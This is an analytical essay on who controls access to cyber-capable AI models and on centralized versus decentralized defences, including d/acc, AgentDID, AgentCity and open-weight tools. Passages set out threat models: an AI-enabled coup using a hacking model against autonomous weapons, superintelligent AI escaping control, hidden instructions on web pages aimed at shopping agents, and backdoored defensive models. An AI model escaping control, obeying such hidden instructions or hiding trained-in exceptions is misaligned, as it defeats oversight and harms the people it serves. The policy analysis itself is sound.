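The Stimson Center essay makes a good case for spending more on repair, since the head start will end anyway. It criticises the Trump administration for restricting models while proposing to cut $700 million from the budget of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The June order also creates a clearinghouse to validate flaws and prioritise repairs. The clearinghouse could relieve the bottleneck if it has enough staff.

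Even a short head start can help people who never get access. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic outside Glasswing is safer once it installs the update. This is the best reason to begin with a few large software makers. But attackers can study an update to learn what it fixed, so a clinic that takes months to install it may be in more danger until it does.

### Who gets to defend themselves first

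Anthropic chose its new partners in June largely by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This rule is sensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with few partners.

However, it tends to leave out specialised software that fewer people use but may depend on completely, such as the controls of a local power station. Schneier expects Mythos to be weaker on this software because its training data included less of it. An attacker who knows the field could make up for that weakness, while the engineers who might defend the station have no access. He argues that fifty companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community, and that a private company should not decide alone which infrastructure to defend first.

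Anthropic also thinks many more defenders need access. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 organisations, so at most one in a thousand of those defenders had Mythos.

Admitting more partners increases the risk that an attacker will gain access. Suppose each partner has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use its account. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% with 50 partners, 18% with 200, and practically 100% with 200,000. A programme of that size can't depend on every member being careful, so the developer has to detect misuse and close accounts.

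Open-source maintainers got some help. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and OpenAI offered selected maintainers of critical projects conditional access to Codex Security. But a volunteer who maintains obscure code that thousands of companies use might not qualify for either programme, and would then have to rely on weaker models or open-source tools.

Small firms had even less assurance of access. Under Trump's order, agencies should help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models "where appropriate", but the order gives none of them a right to the tools. Foreign governments also depended on the developers and on Washington. OpenAI reports that it gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate the model, but permission to evaluate a model does not by itself allow a government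 to use it to defend the country's hospitals.

Gating can also affect competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, another launch partner, sell security products, so early access could help them win customers from firms without it. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All four companies protect many systems and were reasonable choices on security grounds. There is no sign that Anthropic denied anyone access to protect a partner from competition, but outsiders have no good way to check, as with Cloudflare's list of trusted agents.

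OpenAI says it wants clear, objective criteria for access because it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". An automated identity check leaves less room for favouritism than a list of chosen partners, and it can admit far more people. But it shuts out people without official ID and can't reveal intent. OpenAI still vets users more closely for its most permissive models.

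Anthropic responds that its access restrictions are temporary and already easing. By November, security teams could apply for advanced capabilities on several models, including Mythos 5.2, which started at $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. But applicants still need Anthropic's approval, and neither company has described a way to appeal its decisions to an independent party.

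Customers who do get access give the developer a view of their work, which is another example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. If a bank asks Mythos to examine its software, those records may describe flaws that the bank has not yet repaired, which would make them valuable to a thief or an intelligence agency. Anthropic is preparing a system that would monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, which should reduce this danger.

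### When the government chooses the customers

In April, OpenAI had not yet given US government agencies access to GPT-5.4-Cyber and said its internal reviews would guide the decision, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*. About ten weeks later, the government was deciding which OpenAI customers could use the company's next model.

The US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, The Information reported. About 20 organisations received access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI complied but objected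 that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners who need them, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The government lifted the restrictions in early July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denies having given OpenAI a "green light" and says OpenAI didn't need permission. That may be legally right, but the government had forced a rival's models off the market two weeks before the preview began, and no developer could ignore a request after that.

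In April, a defender whom Anthropic turned away could still apply to OpenAI. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026) reports that on 26 June both companies were limiting their newest cyber-capable models to customers the US government had approved. A single government could now exclude a defender from both companies' models, even though there were still two developers.

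A government has some claim to this power because it may know about threats that a company can't see, and because voters can remove it. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that makes the process transparent, fair and clear. But in June, Anthropic objected that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers.

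Under the decision rule for quarantine, a small suspicion can justify a stop if the possible harm is large enough. The government could therefore reasonably have paused Fable 5 while experts checked Amazon's report. But this argument supports a short pause with a stated reason, and the controls lasted 18 days. The Stimson Center essay also raises the possibility of a political motive, because Anthropic and the administration had recently clashed over military use of Claude. The essay doesn't prove one, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the letter left out the reasons.

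The order called for a framework that was supposed to make the process more regular. Officials completed it by 1 August, and the White House then decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute reports that participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, could see the details. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings.

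In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the president to publish the White House framework. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) and asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

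Keeping part of the framework secret makes sense, because developers who knew the exact test for a covered model could train a model to score just below the threshold. But knowing how the government chooses trusted partners, how long a review may last or how a rejected defender can object wouldn't help anyone game the test. Semafor also reports that companies that haven't seen the framework may not volunteer for a review because they don't know enough about it.

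The government's control over access did worse than the developers' on the tests of discretion, exit and contest. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and creates no enforceable rights. A US defender could go to another developer but not to another government. Anthropic got the export controls lifted by negotiating, and it had staff, computing power and early access to offer in return. A small developer would have had much less to offer.

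Ropes & Gray (2026) point out that the NSA, which makes the final decision on covered models, is an intelligence agency and not a civilian regulator. The NSA also advises on the clearinghouse for software flaws. Because it breaks into foreign computers and unrepaired flaws are useful for that, it may not always want the quickest repair. The order contains no independent check on this conflict of interest.

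Foreign countries now have more reason to look for alternatives. The Stimson Center essay warns that they may turn to Chinese models if the United States can withdraw American ones at will. Switching would free them from American control but might make them dependent on China instead, unless they chose open-weight models they could run themselves. It could also leave their defenders with weaker tools for some months.

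### Exclusive access and AI-enabled coups

The most extreme fear about gated models is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a state. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate or at least stand aside, so soldiers or officials can stop it by refusing. A strong hacking model could reduce the number of people needed. If an army relied heavily on autonomous weapons, for example, the plotters might use the model to disable some and take over others during a constitutional crisis, before anyone loyal to the government could respond.

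Restricting access to the strongest defensive models makes it harder for outsiders to use them for attacks and gives the owners of important systems time to fix vulnerabilities. But it does little to stop attacks by people who already have access, such as a developer's senior staff or the officials who decide who gets it. Those officials could also choose who stays vulnerable, for instance by giving the tools to the ministries they run and withholding them from courts, election authorities or regions governed by their opponents.

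This danger is remote for now. The plotters would need a long lead over everyone else and an army that had given much of its force to machines they could hack. Competing developers seem to be only months apart. In June, the companies announced the restrictions publicly and the government lifted them within weeks, which doesn't resemble a coup. But those events do show how quickly control over access can pass from a company to a few officials without a new law.

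Gating makes it easier to control criminals and careless users, because a government can supervise four or five developers more easily than millions of users. But this assumes that the government is trustworthy. If the plotters are in the government, gating means they have fewer people to persuade or threaten.

It would be safer if no single group could both use the strongest models and decide who else may defend against them. Developers could keep records of how their own staff use a gated model and let outsiders inspect the records. Courts, legislatures and election authorities could get defensive access under a rule that the executive can't suspend on its own. Guaranteeing this access would add some risk of leaks, but only a few dozen organisations in most countries would need it, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic expects to need access eventually.

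## Decentralized and open defences

A court with guaranteed access to a strong defensive model still depends on the developer that runs it. The court would be more independent with a defence it could run, inspect and change itself. Many people who distrust large operators therefore want defences to be "open" or "decentralized". These words cover at least four properties, and a tool can have one of them while a single company still controls it.

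### Open source, open weights, local and shared

A program is open source if anyone may read, change and redistribute its code. Open weights let people run a model themselves, but don't necessarily come with its training data or code. A tool runs locally if it works on the user's machine. A tool is governed by many if no person or company can change its rules alone.

| Tool | What it has | What it lacks |
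|---|---|---|
| Systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest | Open source | Open weights, since they relied heavily on closed commercial models |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | Open weights | Shared governance, and public training data |
| CrowdStrike's security software | Runs locally | Open code, and any say for users over its rules |
| SWIFT | Governed by many, through its member banks | Open code, and independence from a central service |

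Local operation, open code and shared governance each limit a different power. A tool that runs locally can work without showing the user's traffic to an operator, but the operator may still control it through updates, as CrowdStrike's customers discovered in 2024. Open code makes it easier for unhappy users to leave, because they can copy the program and maintain their own version. Shared governance helps only those who have a vote, and La Poste had none when SWIFT refused it access.

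Openness also reveals less about a model than about an ordinary program. Anyone can rebuild an open-source program from its code and compare the result with the published version, bit by bit. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) explains that researchers have managed a comparable check of training only for small models, with about a billion parameters. A clinic that downloads a defensive model can test how it behaves but can't confirm that nobody trained it to ignore one particular attacker.

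### Two arguments for spreading defence out

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his approach d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. The argument has four main premises:

1. Some technologies help defenders more than attackers, so people can shift the balance by choosing what to build.
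2. Free societies do best when defence is easy. When it is hard, people fight until the strongest rules them, or a protector takes over for good.
3. The centre can itself be the source of danger or error. Buterin's examples include the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.
4. Holding technology back doesn't work forever, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

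The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which is least certain for tools that find software flaws, since attackers want those too. Buterin takes another objection more seriously, that superintelligent AI may arrive before anyone has built enough defences. One of his answers is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. That would give every owner a reason to secure their machines. But a small clinic that couldn't bear that liability might move its systems to a large cloud host, which would concentrate control again.

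Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend a similar policy, though they take a much calmer view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that organisations take decades to absorb a new technology, even one that improves fast. They also argue that a model often can't distinguish misuse from ordinary use. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender is a charity or a fraudster, so email filters and browsers are better places to stop fraud than the model.

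Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can't restrict powerful AI to a few organizations for long, because training gets cheaper. They say trying leaves society dependent on a few companies whose failure would hurt everyone. They therefore prefer resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, and want governments to help defenders adopt AI.

The attacks of autumn 2026 fit this argument only in part. They relied on familiar weaknesses, which supports spending on ordinary security. But attackers adopted AI within months, with no purchasing process or safety review to slow them down. If organisations are slow to absorb technology, the delay falls mainly on defenders such as hospitals and town councils. Making them resilient then requires somebody to pay for faster adoption, which will often be a government or a large company.

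### Defensive agents on people's own machines

The most decentralized defence is one that each person runs. Buterin imagines an open-source assistant on the user's own device that helps its owner avoid infection during an epidemic. A local guard could similarly protect the traveller's shopping agent. It would scan each web page before the agent does, remove hidden instructions, check the agent's next step against the traveller's limits, and require the traveller's approval for any unusual payment. No outside operator would need to see the trip or decide whether the traveller may take it.

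Open weights make this practical for organisations too. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that defenders can adapt such models and run them on their own infrastructure, which matters when data must stay on site or the internet connection is unreliable. A hospital could investigate a cyberattack without sending patient records to an AI developer.

A local guard has access only to its owner's traffic, though, so it detects new attacks late unless it imports information from elsewhere. It also depends on the software it runs in, which another company may control. uBlock Origin, a popular open-source blocker of ads and malicious pages, runs in the user's browser and uses lists that volunteers maintain. Google changed the rules for extensions in Chrome, and the full version stopped working there. Google cited security, privacy and performance, but it also earns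 most of its money from advertising. Users could still switch to a weaker version or to Firefox.

### Blocklists that several people maintain

Mastodon, a social network made up of thousands of independently run servers, has no central authority that can ban a server from the whole network. Each administrator decides which other servers to block. Few have time to investigate thousands of servers, so they can import blocklists from people they trust. Websites could treat AI agents the same way, with each site choosing its blocklists and overriding any entry.

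A federated list can also require agreement among its maintainers. Suppose seven maintainers judge agents independently, and each catches 80% of harmful agents and wrongly lists 5% of harmless ones. If the common list includes only agents that at least four maintainers have listed, it catches about 97% of harmful agents and wrongly includes about 0.02% of harmless ones.

As with screens, the gain depends on the maintainers judging agents independently. If three maintainers copy a fourth, each of that person's mistakes gets four votes, and the common list again includes at least 5% of harmless agents. Nobody looking at the seven names would notice the copying. Maintainers could reduce the danger by publishing their own evidence for each entry, but this takes time that volunteers may not have.

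An agent's principal may also find it harder to object to a federated list than to a company's, because no central office handles objections. The principal has to persuade several maintainers, then wait for every site to import the correction.

### AgentDID and the return of the trusted issuer

A decentralized identifier, or DID, is a name that its holder creates and controls with a cryptographic key instead of an account at a company. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, combine DIDs with verifiable credentials to let agents check each other. If the traveller's agent used their system to deal with an agent at the railway, the exchange would go as follows:

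1. The traveller creates one pair of keys to manage the agent's identity and another for the agent's daily work. A thief who steals the working key can't take over the identity. The traveller records the DID and the public keys on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.
2. Issuers test the agent's claims, for example by giving it tasks that need a particular tool, and sign credentials for the claims that hold up.
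3. The railway's agent sends a random number. The traveller's agent signs it together with its credentials, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The railway's agent looks up the public key, checks the signatures, and confirms that every issuer is on its own list of trusted issuers.
5. It can then set a small task, such as summarising a text and giving the date, to see whether the other agent is working properly. The two can also compare a short code computed from their conversation, to make sure that neither has lost part of it.

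Xu and colleagues tested the system on a practice version of the Ethereum network. Over 100 trials, registering an identity took about 15.4 seconds on average and would have cost about $0.88 on the real network. A full check took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or fifty ran it at once. That delay would be acceptable before a large purchase, but an agent that compared ten railways one after another would spend over two minutes on checks. Fifty pairs is also a small test for a system meant to serve millions of agents.

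These tests measured speed and cost, not resistance to abuse. At $0.88 each, a ticket tout could register a thousand identities for $880, so registration by itself deters almost nobody. Deterrence therefore depends on the credentials that issuers provide. Xu and colleagues assume that issuers are honest, and they leave privacy to future work. The traveller owns the name but still needs credentials that sites will accept, so control returns to the issuers that most sites trust, as with anonymous credentials.

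*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, describes a system that also gives agents DIDs but explicitly restores central control. Its "Root" service decides which versions of an identity to accept, and directories should show only those. A committee can decide which organisations may run registrars and directories, and Root enforces its decisions. This divides the work among several bodies, and the design allows for separate networks, each with its own Root. Within any one network, however, an agent that Root rejects can keep its identifier but be impossible to find.

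### AgentCity and its panel of judges

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) consider who should make the rules when agents with different owners work together and no owner controls them all. Their proposal divides power roughly as a constitution does.

- **Agents make the rules for their joint work.** Each agent has one vote, and a vote counts only if 60% take part. The result becomes a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that runs automatically.
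- **Software enforces the contracts.** It can freeze an agent whose behaviour departs too far from its usual pattern.
- **Humans judge.** A panel can release or freeze agents, take deposits from their owners, and amend the constitution, which the agents can't change.

Almost nothing is known yet about how well this works. Ruan and Zhang planned 40 runs with 200 agents each and stated in advance which results would count against their claims. When they published the design, those runs were still in progress, and they had completed only pilot studies with five agents. The planned runs use a program with fixed rules in place of human judges, so even a complete success would be little evidence of how a real panel behaves.

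Ruan and Zhang admit that no defence remains if the panel of judges is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile. They require at least five judges and recommend seven. Each judge pays a deposit and loses it if the others find misconduct. Ruan and Zhang's estimates of the bribes an attacker would have to pay depend mostly on the size of these deposits.

| Judges on the panel | Judges to bribe | Cost with the prototype's deposits | Cost with full deposits, for a $100,000 project |
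|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | $25 | $66,667 |
| 5 | 4 | $50 | $80,000 |
| 7 | 5 | $62.50 | $71,429 |

A larger panel doesn't necessarily cost more to bribe, because each judge's deposit shrinks as the panel grows. It mainly makes the bribery harder to keep secret, because more people are involved. The figures are also based on the attacker gaining no more than the value of one project. If the same deposits covered ten projects, $71,429 could buy control over a million dollars' worth of work. A government that can threaten the judges could also control them without paying bribes.

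If fewer than half of the judges are available and free of conflicts of interest, one senior judge may act alone in an emergency. On a panel of seven, this condition is met when four are ill, on holiday or disqualified. The system records the decision and requires an audit afterwards. An emergency power like this is probably unavoidable, since the network could not respond to an attack if no one were able to act, but it sometimes puts one person in charge of a system designed to have no ruler.

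The founders keep influence too. Humans write the constitution, and the design assumes that four official agents can be trusted to register members, run debates, supply evidence and turn decisions into code. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes a larger system from the same organisation, the NetX Foundation. That system has its own token for deposits and penalties. The design may still be sound, but its promoters would gain if agents everywhere had to use it.

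### How well do open tools find and fix flaws?

The evidence for open tools is better in software security. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI systems could find and repair flaws without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems examined about 54 million lines of code from real open-source projects, in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

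DARPA had the finalists publish their systems as open source, so a volunteer who maintains a small program can now use tools that only well-funded teams had before. But the systems relied heavily on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had donated credits to the teams. Anyone who downloads the code must either have an account with such a company or substitute an open-weight model and test how much performance drops.

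Open-weight models can find far fewer vulnerabilities than leading closed models. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) describes a test of seven models on the core of Windows. Each model had the same analysis tools and two virtual machines with no network connection, and the researchers replayed each reported crash on fresh machines to confirm it. Together, the models found 146 previously unknown defects. The three open-weight models found 13 to 19 each, while the leading closed models found 25 to 116.

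The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found flaws more cheaply than any other model. Its discoveries would have earned an estimated $68,000 in rewards, compared with $57,500 for Grok 4.7, and cost a twentieth as much to find. A charity with a small budget might therefore do better with DeepSeek, although it is the weaker model. But only the vendor can repair closed software, so someone who uses an open model to find a flaw in Windows must wait for Microsoft to fix it.

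A low price per report can also mislead. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that defenders should compare the total cost of reaching the same quality, including the cost of checking false reports. Suppose a cheap model produces 1,000 reports at 1 euro each, of which 50 are real, and a strong model produces 100 reports at 20 euros each, of which 50 are also real. If checking each report takes 50 euros of an engineer's time, each real flaw costs 1,020 euros to find with the cheap model and 140 euros with the strong one. If software can check a report for 1 euro, those costs fall to 40 and 42 euros. Good open tools for checking reports may therefore help small defenders as much as better open models would.

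In software security, open models have caught up with closed ones within about a year. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in the field, found that open-weight models matched the first capable systems at finding and confirming flaws after about 10 months, and reached expert level after about a year. The delay was about eight months on security benchmarks and, based on rougher evidence, 10 to 12 months for repairs. The survey treats the delays in real use as upper limits because they are measured up to the first documented success.

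### Attackers download the same models

Each open model that helps a clinic is also available to people who want to attack the clinic, as the NCSC's warning showed. The developer can't take the model back. It also can't repair every copy, because users decide whether to install updates, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. *Can Open Be Too Open?* adds that people who run a model offline may never hear about an update. A flaw in a defender's own model can therefore leave the defender exposed for years.

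Equal access doesn't make attackers and defenders equal, however. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the defender's model finds 16, which the defender repairs before anyone attacks. An attacker with a different but equally good model would find about 80% of the remaining four, or roughly three. If the attacker uses the same model and it finds the same 16, the attacker has nothing to exploit. In practice, two runs of one model find somewhat different flaws, so the attacker would still find some. But defenders benefit from being able to run the same models as their attackers, which open weights allow.

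The advantage disappears if repairs are slow. A model that finds flaws helps attackers more than defenders if the defenders take months to install repairs. Open tools therefore help an organisation with good engineers and automatic updates much more than a water utility whose control software is 15 years old and whose supplier has gone out of business.

### The case for central defence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most general argument for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, cities would probably not have survived. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress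 will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless humanity becomes much better at preventing individual crimes and at governing itself globally.

Ordinary defence might not be enough. Suppose a million people could build such a weapon and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is 63%. A defence that stops 99% of attacks reduces the chance of a disaster to about 1% a year, which still adds up to even odds within 70 years.

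Bostrom describes an extreme remedy in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and sound for machines to examine. He presents it as an illustration and acknowledges that a tyrant could use such a system. Buterin cites the scenario as an example of where centralized defence can lead.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* applies similar reasoning to d/acc. Advanced AI may make devastating weapons cheap, and training such AI gets cheaper every year. Defenders must prepare for every weapon, while an attacker can choose the one they neglected, or release two pandemics at once. The essay accepts that some defences, such as cryptography, are strong and easy to distribute. But one cheap weapon that nobody can defend against would make d/acc fail, so a central authority would have to get the dangerous technology first and keep it from everyone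 else.

The essay then argues that most people might live well even if a handful controlled everything, because a little generosity from a few of them would be enough. This is the case of the kindly master again, applied to the whole world. A commenter replies that the urge to dominate is also common among the powerful, and that ordinary people gained political rights partly because firearms made them dangerous to their rulers. The commenter accepts that, by this reasoning, cheap offensive weapons would be a good thing. This is a poor answer to anyone worried about engineered viruses, which can infect rulers and subjects alike.

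A better reply is that central control carries its own risk. Suppose it cuts the number of people who could use the weapon from a million to a thousand, which lowers the yearly chance of an attack to 0.1%. If those in control also have a 1% chance each year of causing a comparable disaster, through misuse or error, the total risk is slightly higher than with the decentralized defence that stops 99% of attacks. If that chance is 0.1%, central control is about five times safer. Nobody knows these figures, and people's estimates probably depend on how much they trust their government.

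Nouri (2025) makes a far milder proposal in *To defend against malicious AI*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The United States would build a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and act when something departs from it. Nouri argues that export controls and developers' safeguards can't contain a technology that people can copy cheaply and run without permission. The federal government would pay for research, help set standards, test the tools, and help small utilities and schools install them.

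Much of this system could be decentralized. A power company could run a publicly funded model on its own equipment without sending data to the federal government. The government would gain far more power if the models sent data to a national centre, or if insurers and regulators accepted only the tools on an official list. Nouri calls for privacy by design and secure data handling, but doesn't settle who could overrule the system when it blocks something by mistake.

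### Different threats need different defences

How much central control a threat needs depends on how easily people can counter the threat once they know about it. The argument based on a single unstoppable weapon therefore doesn't show that every threat needs central control.

The case for decentralized defence is strongest in software. Copying a repair takes almost no effort, so one good repair can protect millions of machines, including those whose owners have never heard of the flaw. Some central help is still useful, such as a vendor that can send out an update the same day, but a vendor can repair its own product without the power to decide whose agents may use the web.

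**Biology** is harder to defend, because human bodies can't be updated like software. In Buterin's imagined epidemic, air filters, pocket virus detectors and voluntary caution end the outbreak without a lockdown. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve that to 1.5. If 60% of people also take precautions that cut their own contribution to the spread by 60%, the number falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. If the virus were twice as infectious, the same measures would leave the number at 1.92 and the outbreak would grow.

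Open models make this threat more pressing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. But an attacker also needs materials. Nouri proposes that laboratories compare every DNA sequence they produce with a database of dangerous ones. This would centralise control over a narrow and dangerous service without controlling most people's computers. It could fail against something new, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise).

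Disinformation cannot be patched like a software flaw, because people disagree about what is false. Nouri wants models that detect fake images and coordinated accounts before they spread. Detecting a manipulated video is partly a technical matter, but whoever suppresses posts on that basis gains power over public debate. Buterin prefers tools such as Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post on the social network X when users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The code is public and many people write and rate the notes, but X can change the system or switch it off.

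**Superintelligent AI** that escapes human control might leave no chance to respond afterwards, so even Buterin would accept a central measure if he became convinced that liability was not enough. Industrial AI chips would need regular approval to keep running, as in the proposals Perez describes, but three international bodies would have to sign it every week. Consumer hardware would be exempt. The approval would cover all industrial AI chips or none, so nobody could use it to shut down a single company. The aim would be to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

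This limits discretion much better than a switch for individual agents would. But because all three signatures are required, each body could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign, and hospitals and power grids might depend on that AI. The design also works only while dangerous models need industrial hardware. Developers keep getting more from the same chips, and each improvement would either weaken the pause or create pressure to extend it to ordinary computers.

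The same division applies to releasing models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power. A model that can repair software but has little biological knowledge is a good candidate for open release, because defenders can use it widely and it gives less help with the threats that are hardest to counter. Developers would first have to show that they can remove the biological knowledge and that users can't easily train it back in.
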